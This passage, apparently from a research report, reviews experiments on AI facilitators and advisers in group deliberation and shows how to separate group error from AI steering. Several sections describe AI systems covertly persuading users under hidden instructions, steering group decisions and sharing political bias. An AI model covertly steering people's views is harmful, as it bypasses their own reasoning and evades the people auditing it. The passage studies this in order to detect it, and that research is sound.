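Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. A useful next step would be to give the city groups GPT-5 with and without its devil's advocate messages. The city experiment shows that an AI can correct one of a group's failures, the silence of some members, without improving the group's conclusion.

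### What can researchers learn when there is no right answer?

In experiments on contested policies, researchers can measure how well people argue and how far their views shift, but they can't judge whether the conclusions are right. Li and colleagues ran such an experiment with groups whose members had first used a chatbot, answered written questions or watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed, without AI, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

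In groups whose members disagreed about the policy, discussion quality was 0.38 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after the video. The difference was close to zero in groups without opposing views.

Google's language model Gemma 4 both powered the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores could have been biased towards habits of argument that the chatbot had encouraged. Two checks reduce this concern. Gemma's scores for the groups had a correlation of 0.88 with those of a different Google model, and its total scores for a sample of 89 messages had a correlation of 0.70 with those of human raters. Gemma's scores and the human raters' showed almost no correlation on one component, respect for the people a policy affects, so the total scores are more trustworthy than the component scores.

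People who had written about their views were more extreme than people who had watched the video, scoring 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3. Li and colleagues connect this with the theory that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. The effect had disappeared by the end of the group discussion. People who had used the chatbot scored 0.06 higher than the video viewers. Both this difference and the one between the chatbot users and the writers could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI prevents people from becoming more extreme when they reflect alone.

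The study also gives some direct evidence on group polarization. In the 88 groups without opposing views, members became more extreme during the discussion in every condition. Their extremity rose by 0.24 when they had used the chatbot beforehand, 0.35 when they had done the writing task and 0.36 when they had watched the video. The smaller rise after the chatbot could be due to chance. In groups that included both sides, extremity hardly changed. A few minutes with an AI beforehand did not stop like-minded groups from polarizing in an unmoderated chat, although it may have reduced the polarization slightly.

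### Does an equal amount of opinion change rule out steering?

The chatbot affected when people changed their answers. Before the group discussion, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of the writers and 17.4% of the video viewers. During the discussion, the video viewers changed their answers more, by an average of 0.70 points compared with 0.55 for the chatbot users. Over the whole experiment, the average change was almost the same in each condition, at 0.73 points after the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not "systematically steer or over-influence participants".

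These averages treat moves up and down the same, so they are weak evidence about steering. Suppose 100 people deliberate without AI, and 50 move up one point while 50 move down one point. Another 100 use a chatbot that persuades all of them to move up one point. The average size of the change is one point in both groups, but the average opinion changes only in the chatbot group, where it rises by one point.

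Li and colleagues also report that the direction of change didn't differ between the conditions, which is better evidence. On average, people moved against facial recognition and work requirements whether or not they had used the chatbot. The study could still have missed a small difference. Opposite effects could also cancel out in the average, for example if the chatbot made supporters less favourable and opponents more favourable.

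Even identical final opinions wouldn't show whether the chatbot steered people, because steering concerns how they reached their views. The chatbot had to stay neutral, but its instructions allowed it to introduce a competing consideration when that seemed useful, and its choice of consideration could have influenced people. Group members might then have had less effect on one another, since some had already changed their minds. Chatbot users were also more likely to look for outside information, partly because the AI suggested searching when they asked it a factual question. If that information changed their views, the AI had informed them rather than steered them.

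The experiment found that AI assistance improved how people with opposing views talk to each other, and it found no sign that the AI steered their opinions on three policies. But Li and colleagues warn that even an AI designed to be neutral could subtly steer opinion.

### Can AI affect who people talk to?

Like-minded groups tend to polarize when they talk freely, and outside experiments people usually choose whom they talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment that gave participants this choice by letting them move between chat rooms. The 711 participants took part in 80 sessions, each with 6 to 15 people spread over several rooms. Each session had four three-minute discussions of a controversial topic.

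Some participants wrote without help. Others received suggested messages from a language model, which they could use or ignore. In one version the suggestions expressed only the writer's position, and in another they also considered the views of the rest of the group.

The researchers measured segregation, the tendency of people to share a room with others who hold the same opinion. Suppose four supporters and four opponents of kidney sales are split evenly between two rooms. If each side has its own room, all three of the other people in a person's room agree with them. If each room has two people from each side, only one of the three does.

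Segregation hardly changed when the AI's suggestions expressed only the writer's position, but it fell significantly when they were also tailored to the other people in the room. Conversations also became more positive in tone, which helped keep mixed rooms together. Many participants used few or none of the suggestions, so a small number of friendlier messages may have been enough to reduce segregation.

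In a later experiment, Huq and colleagues told participants to communicate in the same considerate way, without any AI suggestions. This had no detectable effect on segregation, perhaps because people find such advice hard to follow in the middle of an argument. But the main experiment took place in the summer of 2025 and this one in May 2026, so the comparison between AI suggestions and plain instructions is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

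The main result suggests that AI can help at an earlier stage than in the other trials, because keeping groups mixed removes one of the conditions for polarization. If people without AI sort themselves into like-minded groups while people with AI stay in mixed ones, the two sets of people may also reach different conclusions even if the AI never argues about the topic.

Whether this counts as steering depends on why people stay. Someone who stays in a mixed room because the AI helped an opponent express a view clearly and politely would probably be glad of that help. But if they stayed because the AI made the opponent sound far more sympathetic than they really were, they might feel misled on finding out.

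### Can a neutral facilitator shift a group's decision?

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that one can. In two studies with 879 participants in total, groups of three decided how to divide real donations totaling $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members considered three charities, privately chose a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately chose again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

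The larger study had 225 groups, and each went through one round without AI and two with a facilitator based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator summarized the discussion. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, stepped in when it found a problem such as a silent member or an agreement without reasons. Both had instructions to stay neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

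Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement compared with unassisted discussion. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. There was little room for improvement because at least half of the unassisted groups ended in complete agreement.

The decisions did change. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups with summaries gave 3.8 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organizations. Groups with the principles-based facilitator gave it 5.5 points less. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering".

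They also report that a Gemini facilitator raised allocations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare. That result comes from the smaller study, which compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models in 68 groups and had no rounds without AI. The researchers therefore compared these groups with unassisted groups from the other study, so some other difference between the studies could explain the increase.

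The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible comparisons, and about one should look significant at the 5% level by chance. The reported p-value was below 0.001, which is low enough to allow for this. The test may still exaggerate the certainty, because only about 75 groups in each condition considered the fund, once each, and the responses of three people who have just agreed on a split aren't independent. The researchers also compared final allocations instead of changes from members' first choices, so some of the difference might have existed before the discussion.

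The facilitators proposed nothing themselves, but they still affected how groups divided the money. From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators did this by repeating members' proposals, which made unusual ones seem more important. Suppose three members want to give the fund 40%, 30% and 10%, an average of 27%. The facilitator restates the third member's split in neat, official-sounding language. The group starts to bargain from there and settles on 20%, though nobody has heard a new reason to give the fund less. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, too, repetition changed people's judgments even when it added no information.

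If this explanation is right, the facilitators steered their groups, even though nobody designed them to. But repeating an unusual proposal can also correct a problem in groups without a facilitator, where two members who agree may ignore a third who might have a good reason to prefer another charity. Since there is no correct way to divide the donations, the shift of 5.5 points can't show which explanation is better.

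### Would participants notice?

Participants' opinions of the facilitators were a poor guide to what the facilitators did. At the end of the study, they tended to prefer the rounds with an AI, and many said that the AI had included everyone. Yet the messages were no more evenly divided among members than in rounds without AI, and members together wrote slightly fewer, 14 per round instead of 15.

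Parisi and colleagues also write that participants reported trusting the process more when facilitators influenced the outcome. However, their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and answers to the closest questions show no increase. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and the average for feeling heard was 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that people can prefer an AI facilitator and find it inclusive while it shifts their decision. If members of the AI-assisted kidney panel praised their adviser as fair, the city would learn very little about whether the adviser had steered them.

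### What if the AI writes the group's conclusion?

An AI has more influence still when it drafts the statement that a group is asked to endorse. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later assessment partly by the same researchers, explain how it works:

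1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's common ground.
3. Another model uses each member's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the members the most successful drafts.
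5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system writes revised statements in response. The members rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes. In the 2024 experiments, participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This comparison can't show what a group would do by itself, but the 2024 research also included people who saw each other's opinions without any mediation, which is closer to an unassisted group. According to Huq and colleagues, these people did not converge in the same way. This suggests that the mediation caused the convergence, though people who only read each other's opinions can't question them as a real panel would.

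Less division is not evidence that a group has reached a better conclusion. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. Good arguments could have caused this, because they should persuade people in any group, but so could a slight bias in the AI's drafts, because the same system wrote for every group.

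The researchers also checked whose views the statements reflected. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the members wrote criticisms, the revised statements tended to give minority opinions more weight than that. One possible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it.

This could correct a flaw in the deliberation if the minority would otherwise have kept quiet, as often happens in unassisted groups. It could also produce a statement that misrepresents what most members think. Members vote on the drafts, which offers some protection, but they can only choose from those they see.

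Tessler and colleagues argue that designers should decide openly how a mediator weighs people's views and then keep checking that it weighs them that way. Language models are hard to inspect and can be unpredictable, so participants may struggle to trust that a statement fairly represents them. When the researchers removed parts of the Habermas Machine to see which mattered most, they found that the simulated election was mainly responsible for the statements people liked. The election's rules are also the easiest part to adjust, for example to give minorities more say.

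An earlier version of the system shows how much such a choice can matter. Its developers compared several rules, including one that counted everybody's preferences equally and one that considered only the least satisfied person. Suppose five members of the kidney panel would rate two draft statements as follows, from 0 to 10:

| | Four members | Fifth member | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
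| Allow a trial of legal sales | 9 each | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Allow a trial only if no seller is in debt | 7 each | 5 | 6.6 | 5 |

The rule that counts everyone equally selects the first statement, and the rule that protects the least satisfied member selects the second. The panel would publish a different conclusion under each rule, even though its members' views are the same and the AI has not tried to persuade anyone.

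## How can a gap be divided between group error and steering?

Let A be the average conclusion of the AI-assisted groups, U the average conclusion of the unassisted groups, and F the average view that members would hold on full consideration. If the city assigns people to groups at random, F is the same for both kinds of group, apart from chance. The gap is then

A − U = (A − F) − (U − F)

where A − F is the error of the assisted groups and U − F is the error of the unassisted ones. The city can measure A and U, but nobody can observe F.

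Suppose the city asks a new set of residents how strongly they oppose legal kidney sales, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), so a higher number now means more opposition. They average 6.0 before discussion. Afterward, the unassisted groups average 7.6 and the assisted groups 6.2, a gap of −1.4.

| If F is | Error of assisted groups (A − F) | Error of unassisted groups (U − F) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
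| 5.0 | +1.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| 6.2 | 0 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 6.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| 7.6 | −1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 9.0 | −2.8 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

All five rows fit the results equally well, because subtracting one error from the other removes F. Running more groups would give the city more precise values of A and U but no information about F.

Unless the gap is zero, it does set a minimum for the larger of the two errors, which is half the gap. If the two averages are 1.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.7 or more from F.

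A − F also doesn't measure steering. In the first row, the assisted groups are 1.2 from F, but that distance may be part of the same error the unassisted groups made. To learn what caused the gap, the city has to vary the possible causes.

### Adding one feature at a time

Suppose the groups that ended at 7.6 talked without a briefing, a moderator or rules, while the assisted groups had all three as well as an AI adviser. The comparison then mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of better meetings. The city can separate the two effects by running two more kinds of group.

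| Kind of group | Final average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no AI | 7.6 | |
| Well structured, no AI | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Well structured, AI that helps only with process | 6.7 | −0.2 |
| Well structured, AI that also gives facts and advice | 6.2 | −0.5 |

Half of the gap appears before any group has used an AI.

The step of 0.7 shows that structured meetings lead people to a different conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the difference is group error. The structure could have introduced an error, for example if the briefing included too little about how poor sellers fare and so lowered opposition in every structured group. If F is 8.0, the ordinary groups were wrong by 0.4 and the structured ones by 1.1. The evidence that the 0.7 is group error would be stronger if two briefings by different authors gave the same result.

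The step of 0.2 may reflect steering as well as the correction of group error, even though the AI offered no facts or opinions about kidneys. Help with process can also steer a group. In Parisi and colleagues' study, neutral facilitators lowered one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points, which would be 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 10, more than the whole step here.

The step of 0.5 mixes useful information with steering, and the two are hard to separate. In an experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the more people said they had learned from a strategy, the more it tended to change their attitudes, with a correlation of 0.85. We would expect this if people respond to good information, but they can also feel they have learned something from a false claim or from true claims that all favour one side.

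*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used to influence someone. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and respects a person's autonomy, while manipulation deliberately bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This distinction helps when reading a transcript, but manipulation is a narrower category than steering, because an adviser can steer people without anyone intending it.

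To divide the 0.5 further, the city could collect the facts the adviser gave, have experts check them, and hand them on a printed sheet to structured groups whose AI helps only with process. If those groups ended at 6.4, the facts would account for 0.3 of the step, and the remaining 0.2 would come from the adviser's opinions or the way it presented the facts. The 0.3 could still include steering if the adviser had chosen facts from one side. To check, the city could give other groups both that sheet and a second one with relevant facts that the experts think the adviser left out. If these groups ended at 6.6, the adviser's selection of facts had lowered opposition by 0.2.

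Li and colleagues' experiment is a short version of such a ladder, in which people watched a video, answered written questions or used a chatbot before a group discussion. The discussion then narrowed the distance between a group's most extreme opinions by 0.37 points in the video condition, 0.45 in the question condition and 0.56 in the chatbot condition. So most of the convergence happened without any prior reflection, and the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

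### Does the order of the steps matter?

The ladder adds structure first and AI second. Suppose the city also gives the full AI adviser to some ordinary groups, and they end at 6.4.

| | No AI | AI adviser | Effect of the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 7.6 | 6.4 | −1.2 |
| Structured groups | 6.9 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| Effect of structure | −0.7 | −0.2 | |

If we add structure first, structure and the adviser each account for 0.7 of the gap. If we add the adviser first, it accounts for 1.2 and structure for only 0.2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two effects overlap by 0.5, and the overlap is counted toward whichever we add first. The effects may overlap because the briefing and the adviser supply the same missing argument.

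One way to divide the gap is to average each factor's effect over the two orders, which gives 0.45 to structure and 0.95 to the adviser. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. The division is fair, but it doesn't describe what happened in any group. The city would do better to report all four averages and use the effect that fits its decision. If it already runs well-structured panels, the relevant effect is the 0.7 that an adviser adds to them. If it wants to know what happens when residents bring chatbots to ordinary meetings, the relevant effect is 1.2.

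The overlap also has two possible explanations. The adviser may have less effect in structured groups because those groups have already corrected the mistakes it would correct, or because a moderator and a balanced briefing protect members from a one-sided adviser. The extra 0.5 in ordinary groups is repair under the first explanation and steering under the second.

### How many groups would the city need?

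If the final averages of similar groups have a standard deviation of s, and the city runs n groups of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two kinds is

s × √(2/n)

With a standard deviation of 0.8, this gives:

| Groups of each kind | Standard error of a difference | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | ±2.2 |
| 10 | 0.36 | ±0.7 |
| 40 | 0.18 | ±0.35 |

With one group of each kind, even the whole gap of 1.4 could easily be due to chance. With ten of each, the whole gap is clear, the step of 0.7 is borderline, and the steps of 0.5 and 0.2 are too small to detect reliably. With forty of each, the steps of 0.7 and 0.5 are both clear, but the step of 0.2 is only slightly larger than its standard error.

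To have an 80% chance of detecting a step of size d at the usual 5% level, the city needs about 15.7 × s²/d² groups of each kind. That is 21 groups for the step of 0.7, 41 for the step of 0.5 and about 250 for the step of 0.2. Detecting the overlap of 0.5 between structure and the adviser takes 81 groups of each kind, because the overlap is a difference between two differences, so its estimate has twice the variance of the estimate for a single step.

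The city can use fewer groups if it adjusts for each group's starting average. If starting and final averages correlate at 0.6, the adjustment lowers the unexplained standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.64, and detecting the step of 0.5 takes only about 26 groups of each kind.

The US National Institutes of Health advises researchers to treat people as a cluster if they share a group or the person who delivers the treatment. Groups that use the same AI model similarly share an adviser. Forty such groups provide forty observations of how groups behave but only one of a model, so they can show what that model does but not what AI advisers do in general.

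### What would point to group error?

If an unassisted group goes wrong by itself, its conclusion should depend on features of the group unrelated to the merits of kidney sales. The city can look for three kinds of dependence.

One is that the outcome depends on the initial lean. Suppose ordinary groups that start at 5.5 end at 6.5, while those that start at 6.5 end at 8.7. The difference between them has grown from 1.0 to 2.2, as we would expect if each group strengthens its own lean. If a single good argument had persuaded everyone, both sets of groups should have risen by about the same amount.

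The test can fail in two ways. Groups that start with more opposition may contain people whose values give them better reasons to oppose sales, so their larger shift may be justified. Luskin and colleagues therefore call the pattern of polarization across many groups only a "rough diagnostic" of how well people deliberated. An adviser that tells people what they want to hear can also produce the same pattern. Groups that lean against sales will hear more arguments against sales, and the assisted groups will move apart as if they had polarized by themselves.

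Another sign is that a group changes its view when it learns facts it had missed. The city can test for this by giving both kinds of group the same full list of considerations after the final questionnaire. If the ordinary groups fell from 7.6 to 7.0 while the assisted groups stayed at 6.2, the ordinary groups had probably missed something that mattered to them. If the assisted groups moved instead, their adviser had probably left something out. In experiments with a known answer, researchers can check which facts a group mentioned, as Córdova and colleagues did when they tested an AI facilitator. On kidney sales, somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. Members who don't move may also only have become attached to their conclusions.

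The city can also choose the first speaker at random to test whether that person affects where the group ends up. Suppose groups end 0.8 higher when the first speaker opposes sales than when that person favours them. Because the choice was random, the first speaker must have caused the difference. The difference might not be an error, since a first speaker can also persuade people with good reasons. But opponents and supporters should be equally likely to have good reasons that others would miss, unless one side has the better case.

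Even a large effect of this kind explains little of the gap between forty groups of one kind and forty of another. If half of the first speakers oppose sales and half favour them, their influence pulls some groups up and others down, and the average hardly changes. If 60% oppose sales, the average rises by only 0.08 (a tenth of the groups times 0.8). First speakers mainly increase the differences between groups of the same kind, which is a good reason to run many groups.

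### What would point to steering?

If an adviser steers people, their conclusion should depend on which adviser they have, so the simplest test is to replace the model. Suppose half of the assisted groups use one company's model and end at 5.8, while the other half use another company's and end at 6.6. With random assignment and enough groups, the models must have caused the 0.8 difference. But that doesn't show which model steered its groups, or whether either did, because one may have been better informed.

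Models differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

If replacing the model makes no difference, the models may still share a bias. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models from nine developers in five countries write passages for and against positions on 14 political topics. Another model judged whether each pair of passages served both sides equally well, and rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. On the worst topics, which were gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and all 11 models favoured the same side. A city that replaced one of these models with another would keep the bias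 and might conclude that there was none. The judge was itself a language model, but judges from three developers agreed about the topics and the direction of the imbalance, though not about how common it was.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose the same wrong answers even when their developers and designs differ, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier evidence that a difference in developer or architecture is a weak sign that two models will fail independently.

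In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers had become known, and found an average correlation of 0.77. With errors that correlated, averaging the three models would reduce random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)). However, the 0.77 correlation overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. When something unpredictable happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned well and independently.

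The city could vary the language as well as the model. Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where they fell between the model's own arguments for and against. The language of the request explained 62% of the systematic variation, while everything to do with the choice of model explained 12%. If an adviser leans one way on kidney sales in English and another way in Spanish, something other than the evidence is probably influencing it. But the test needs many versions of each question, since 88% of the total variation was between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the researchers worded the request in different ways.

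Another test is to change the adviser's instructions. Suppose groups end at 6.2 with a neutral adviser, at 5.4 when the city secretly tells it to favour sales, and at 7.4 when the city tells it to oppose them. This would show that the adviser can steer groups, but not that the neutral version did. The neutral result is a little closer to 5.4 than to 7.4, but that may be because the arguments for sales are better. A bias the model acquired in training could also affect all three results without showing up as a difference between them.

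### What if the answer later becomes known?

On factual questions, researchers can compare how far people moved toward the truth with how far they moved toward the AI's view. Spiro did this with 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The analysis fits this equation to the change in the community's forecast:

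change = b₀ + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (AI's forecast − earlier forecast)

b₁ measures movement toward the truth, and b₂ measures any further movement toward the AI. Forecasts moved in the AI's direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But once Spiro allowed for movement toward the truth, b₂ was estimated at 0.023, and its true value could easily be zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it doesn't settle the question. It also couldn't distinguish forecasters who had used an AI from those who hadn't.

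The city can't check answers about the morality of kidney sales against a later outcome, but it could add factual questions, such as how many transplants a trial in another region will produce by the end of the year. If the adviser usually moves people toward the correct answers to these questions, that is some evidence that it informs them well. But the adviser could forecast accurately and still steer people on how much the risks to poor sellers should matter.

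Spiro's data also suggest why a small gap may be misleading. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as the AI models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion. But if models have learned people's biases from what people have written, A − F and U − F will tend to have the same sign, and much of the error will cancel out in the gap.

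### DeliberationBench as a real case

DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, shows how difficult it is to divide the gap with real data. The Deliberative Polls serve as the unassisted groups. The AI conversations covered the same 65 proposals and used six models, which were not instructed to persuade and were told only to keep their names and makers secret.

The average shifts were similar, both on US politics and on how AI chatbots should behave. People who had chatted with an AI about travel did not show a similar average shift, so discussing the topic must have mattered.

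However, the spread of opinion rose after the AI conversations and fell in the polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose two people start at 4 and 6. They might end at 5 and 6 in a poll, and at 4.2 and 6.8 after talking to an AI. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, so comparing only the averages would show no difference, even though the poll brought the two people closer together and the AI moved them further apart.

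The benchmark includes a version of the model test. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on opinion, even though participants rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging. It is evidence against a strong bias in only one company's model. But six models with a shared bias would give the same result, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work that found highly correlated political biases across models.

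Similar average shifts mean that A − U is small, so the AI conversations and the polls either both brought people close to F or both left them away from it in the same direction. The second is realistic because briefing writers and the companies that train models draw on many of the same published sources.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that where the shifts differ, the AI may have had the better influence. Suppose a briefing leaves out the cost of a proposal, and support rises by 0.5 in the poll. An AI that mentions the cost might lower support by 0.3. The benchmark would record a large divergence, although the AI's users were better informed. This is partly why the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They would be especially concerned about divergences that benefit the model's developer.

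### How large could steering be?

The best evidence on the likely size of steering comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other common features, which 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Other users had the same chatbot without this instruction. After another eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

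Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.49. These shifts would be about 0.1 and 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks are probably also a weak way to change someone's mind. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people the chatbot reached because of its instruction was still only 0.09 points on the five-point scale. Users likely to give the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those likely to give it the fewest, but they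 were no more persuaded.

Members of a deliberating group are in a different position, because they consult the adviser about the question they have to decide. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some users and to give others a balanced account. The hidden slant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

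To compare these effects with the steps in the city's experiment, suppose individual views on kidney sales have a standard deviation of 3 on the 0-to-10 scale.

| What people experienced | Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent on the kidney scale |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a covert persuader | 0.034 | 0.1 |
| The same, for people it reached | 0.068 | 0.2 |
| A set discussion with a hidden slant | 0.168 | 0.5 |
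| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 1.1 |

An adviser that only gave occasional hints would be unlikely to produce the whole step of 0.5 between the groups with process-only AI and those with a full adviser, but one that discussed the question at length with a hidden slant could. The city can't tell from the size of the step whether steering explains it, because accurate information could have an effect of the same size.

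These figures are a rough guide. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they used ordinary models with a deliberately restrained instruction, and a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect. Every participant talked to the chatbot alone. In a group, a sceptical member could point out that the chatbot keeps returning to the same argument, but a member it has persuaded could also pass that argument on to the others.

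People would probably not notice a subtle slant. The covert chatbot raised users' ratings of its bias by only 0.12 standard deviations and of its intent to persuade by only 0.13, while the openly persuasive chatbot raised them by 1.28 and 1.55. An outside check may work better. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could send it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change in its answers. This would detect a new instruction, but not a slant that the model has always had.

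Their design also shows how a comparison of averages can miss steering. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. Suppose half the members of an assisted group start at 3 on the kidney scale and half at 9, and such an adviser moves them by 1.2 each, to 4.2 and 7.8. The average is 6.0 before and after, so a city that compared only the averages would find no effect, even though the adviser had shifted every member's view.
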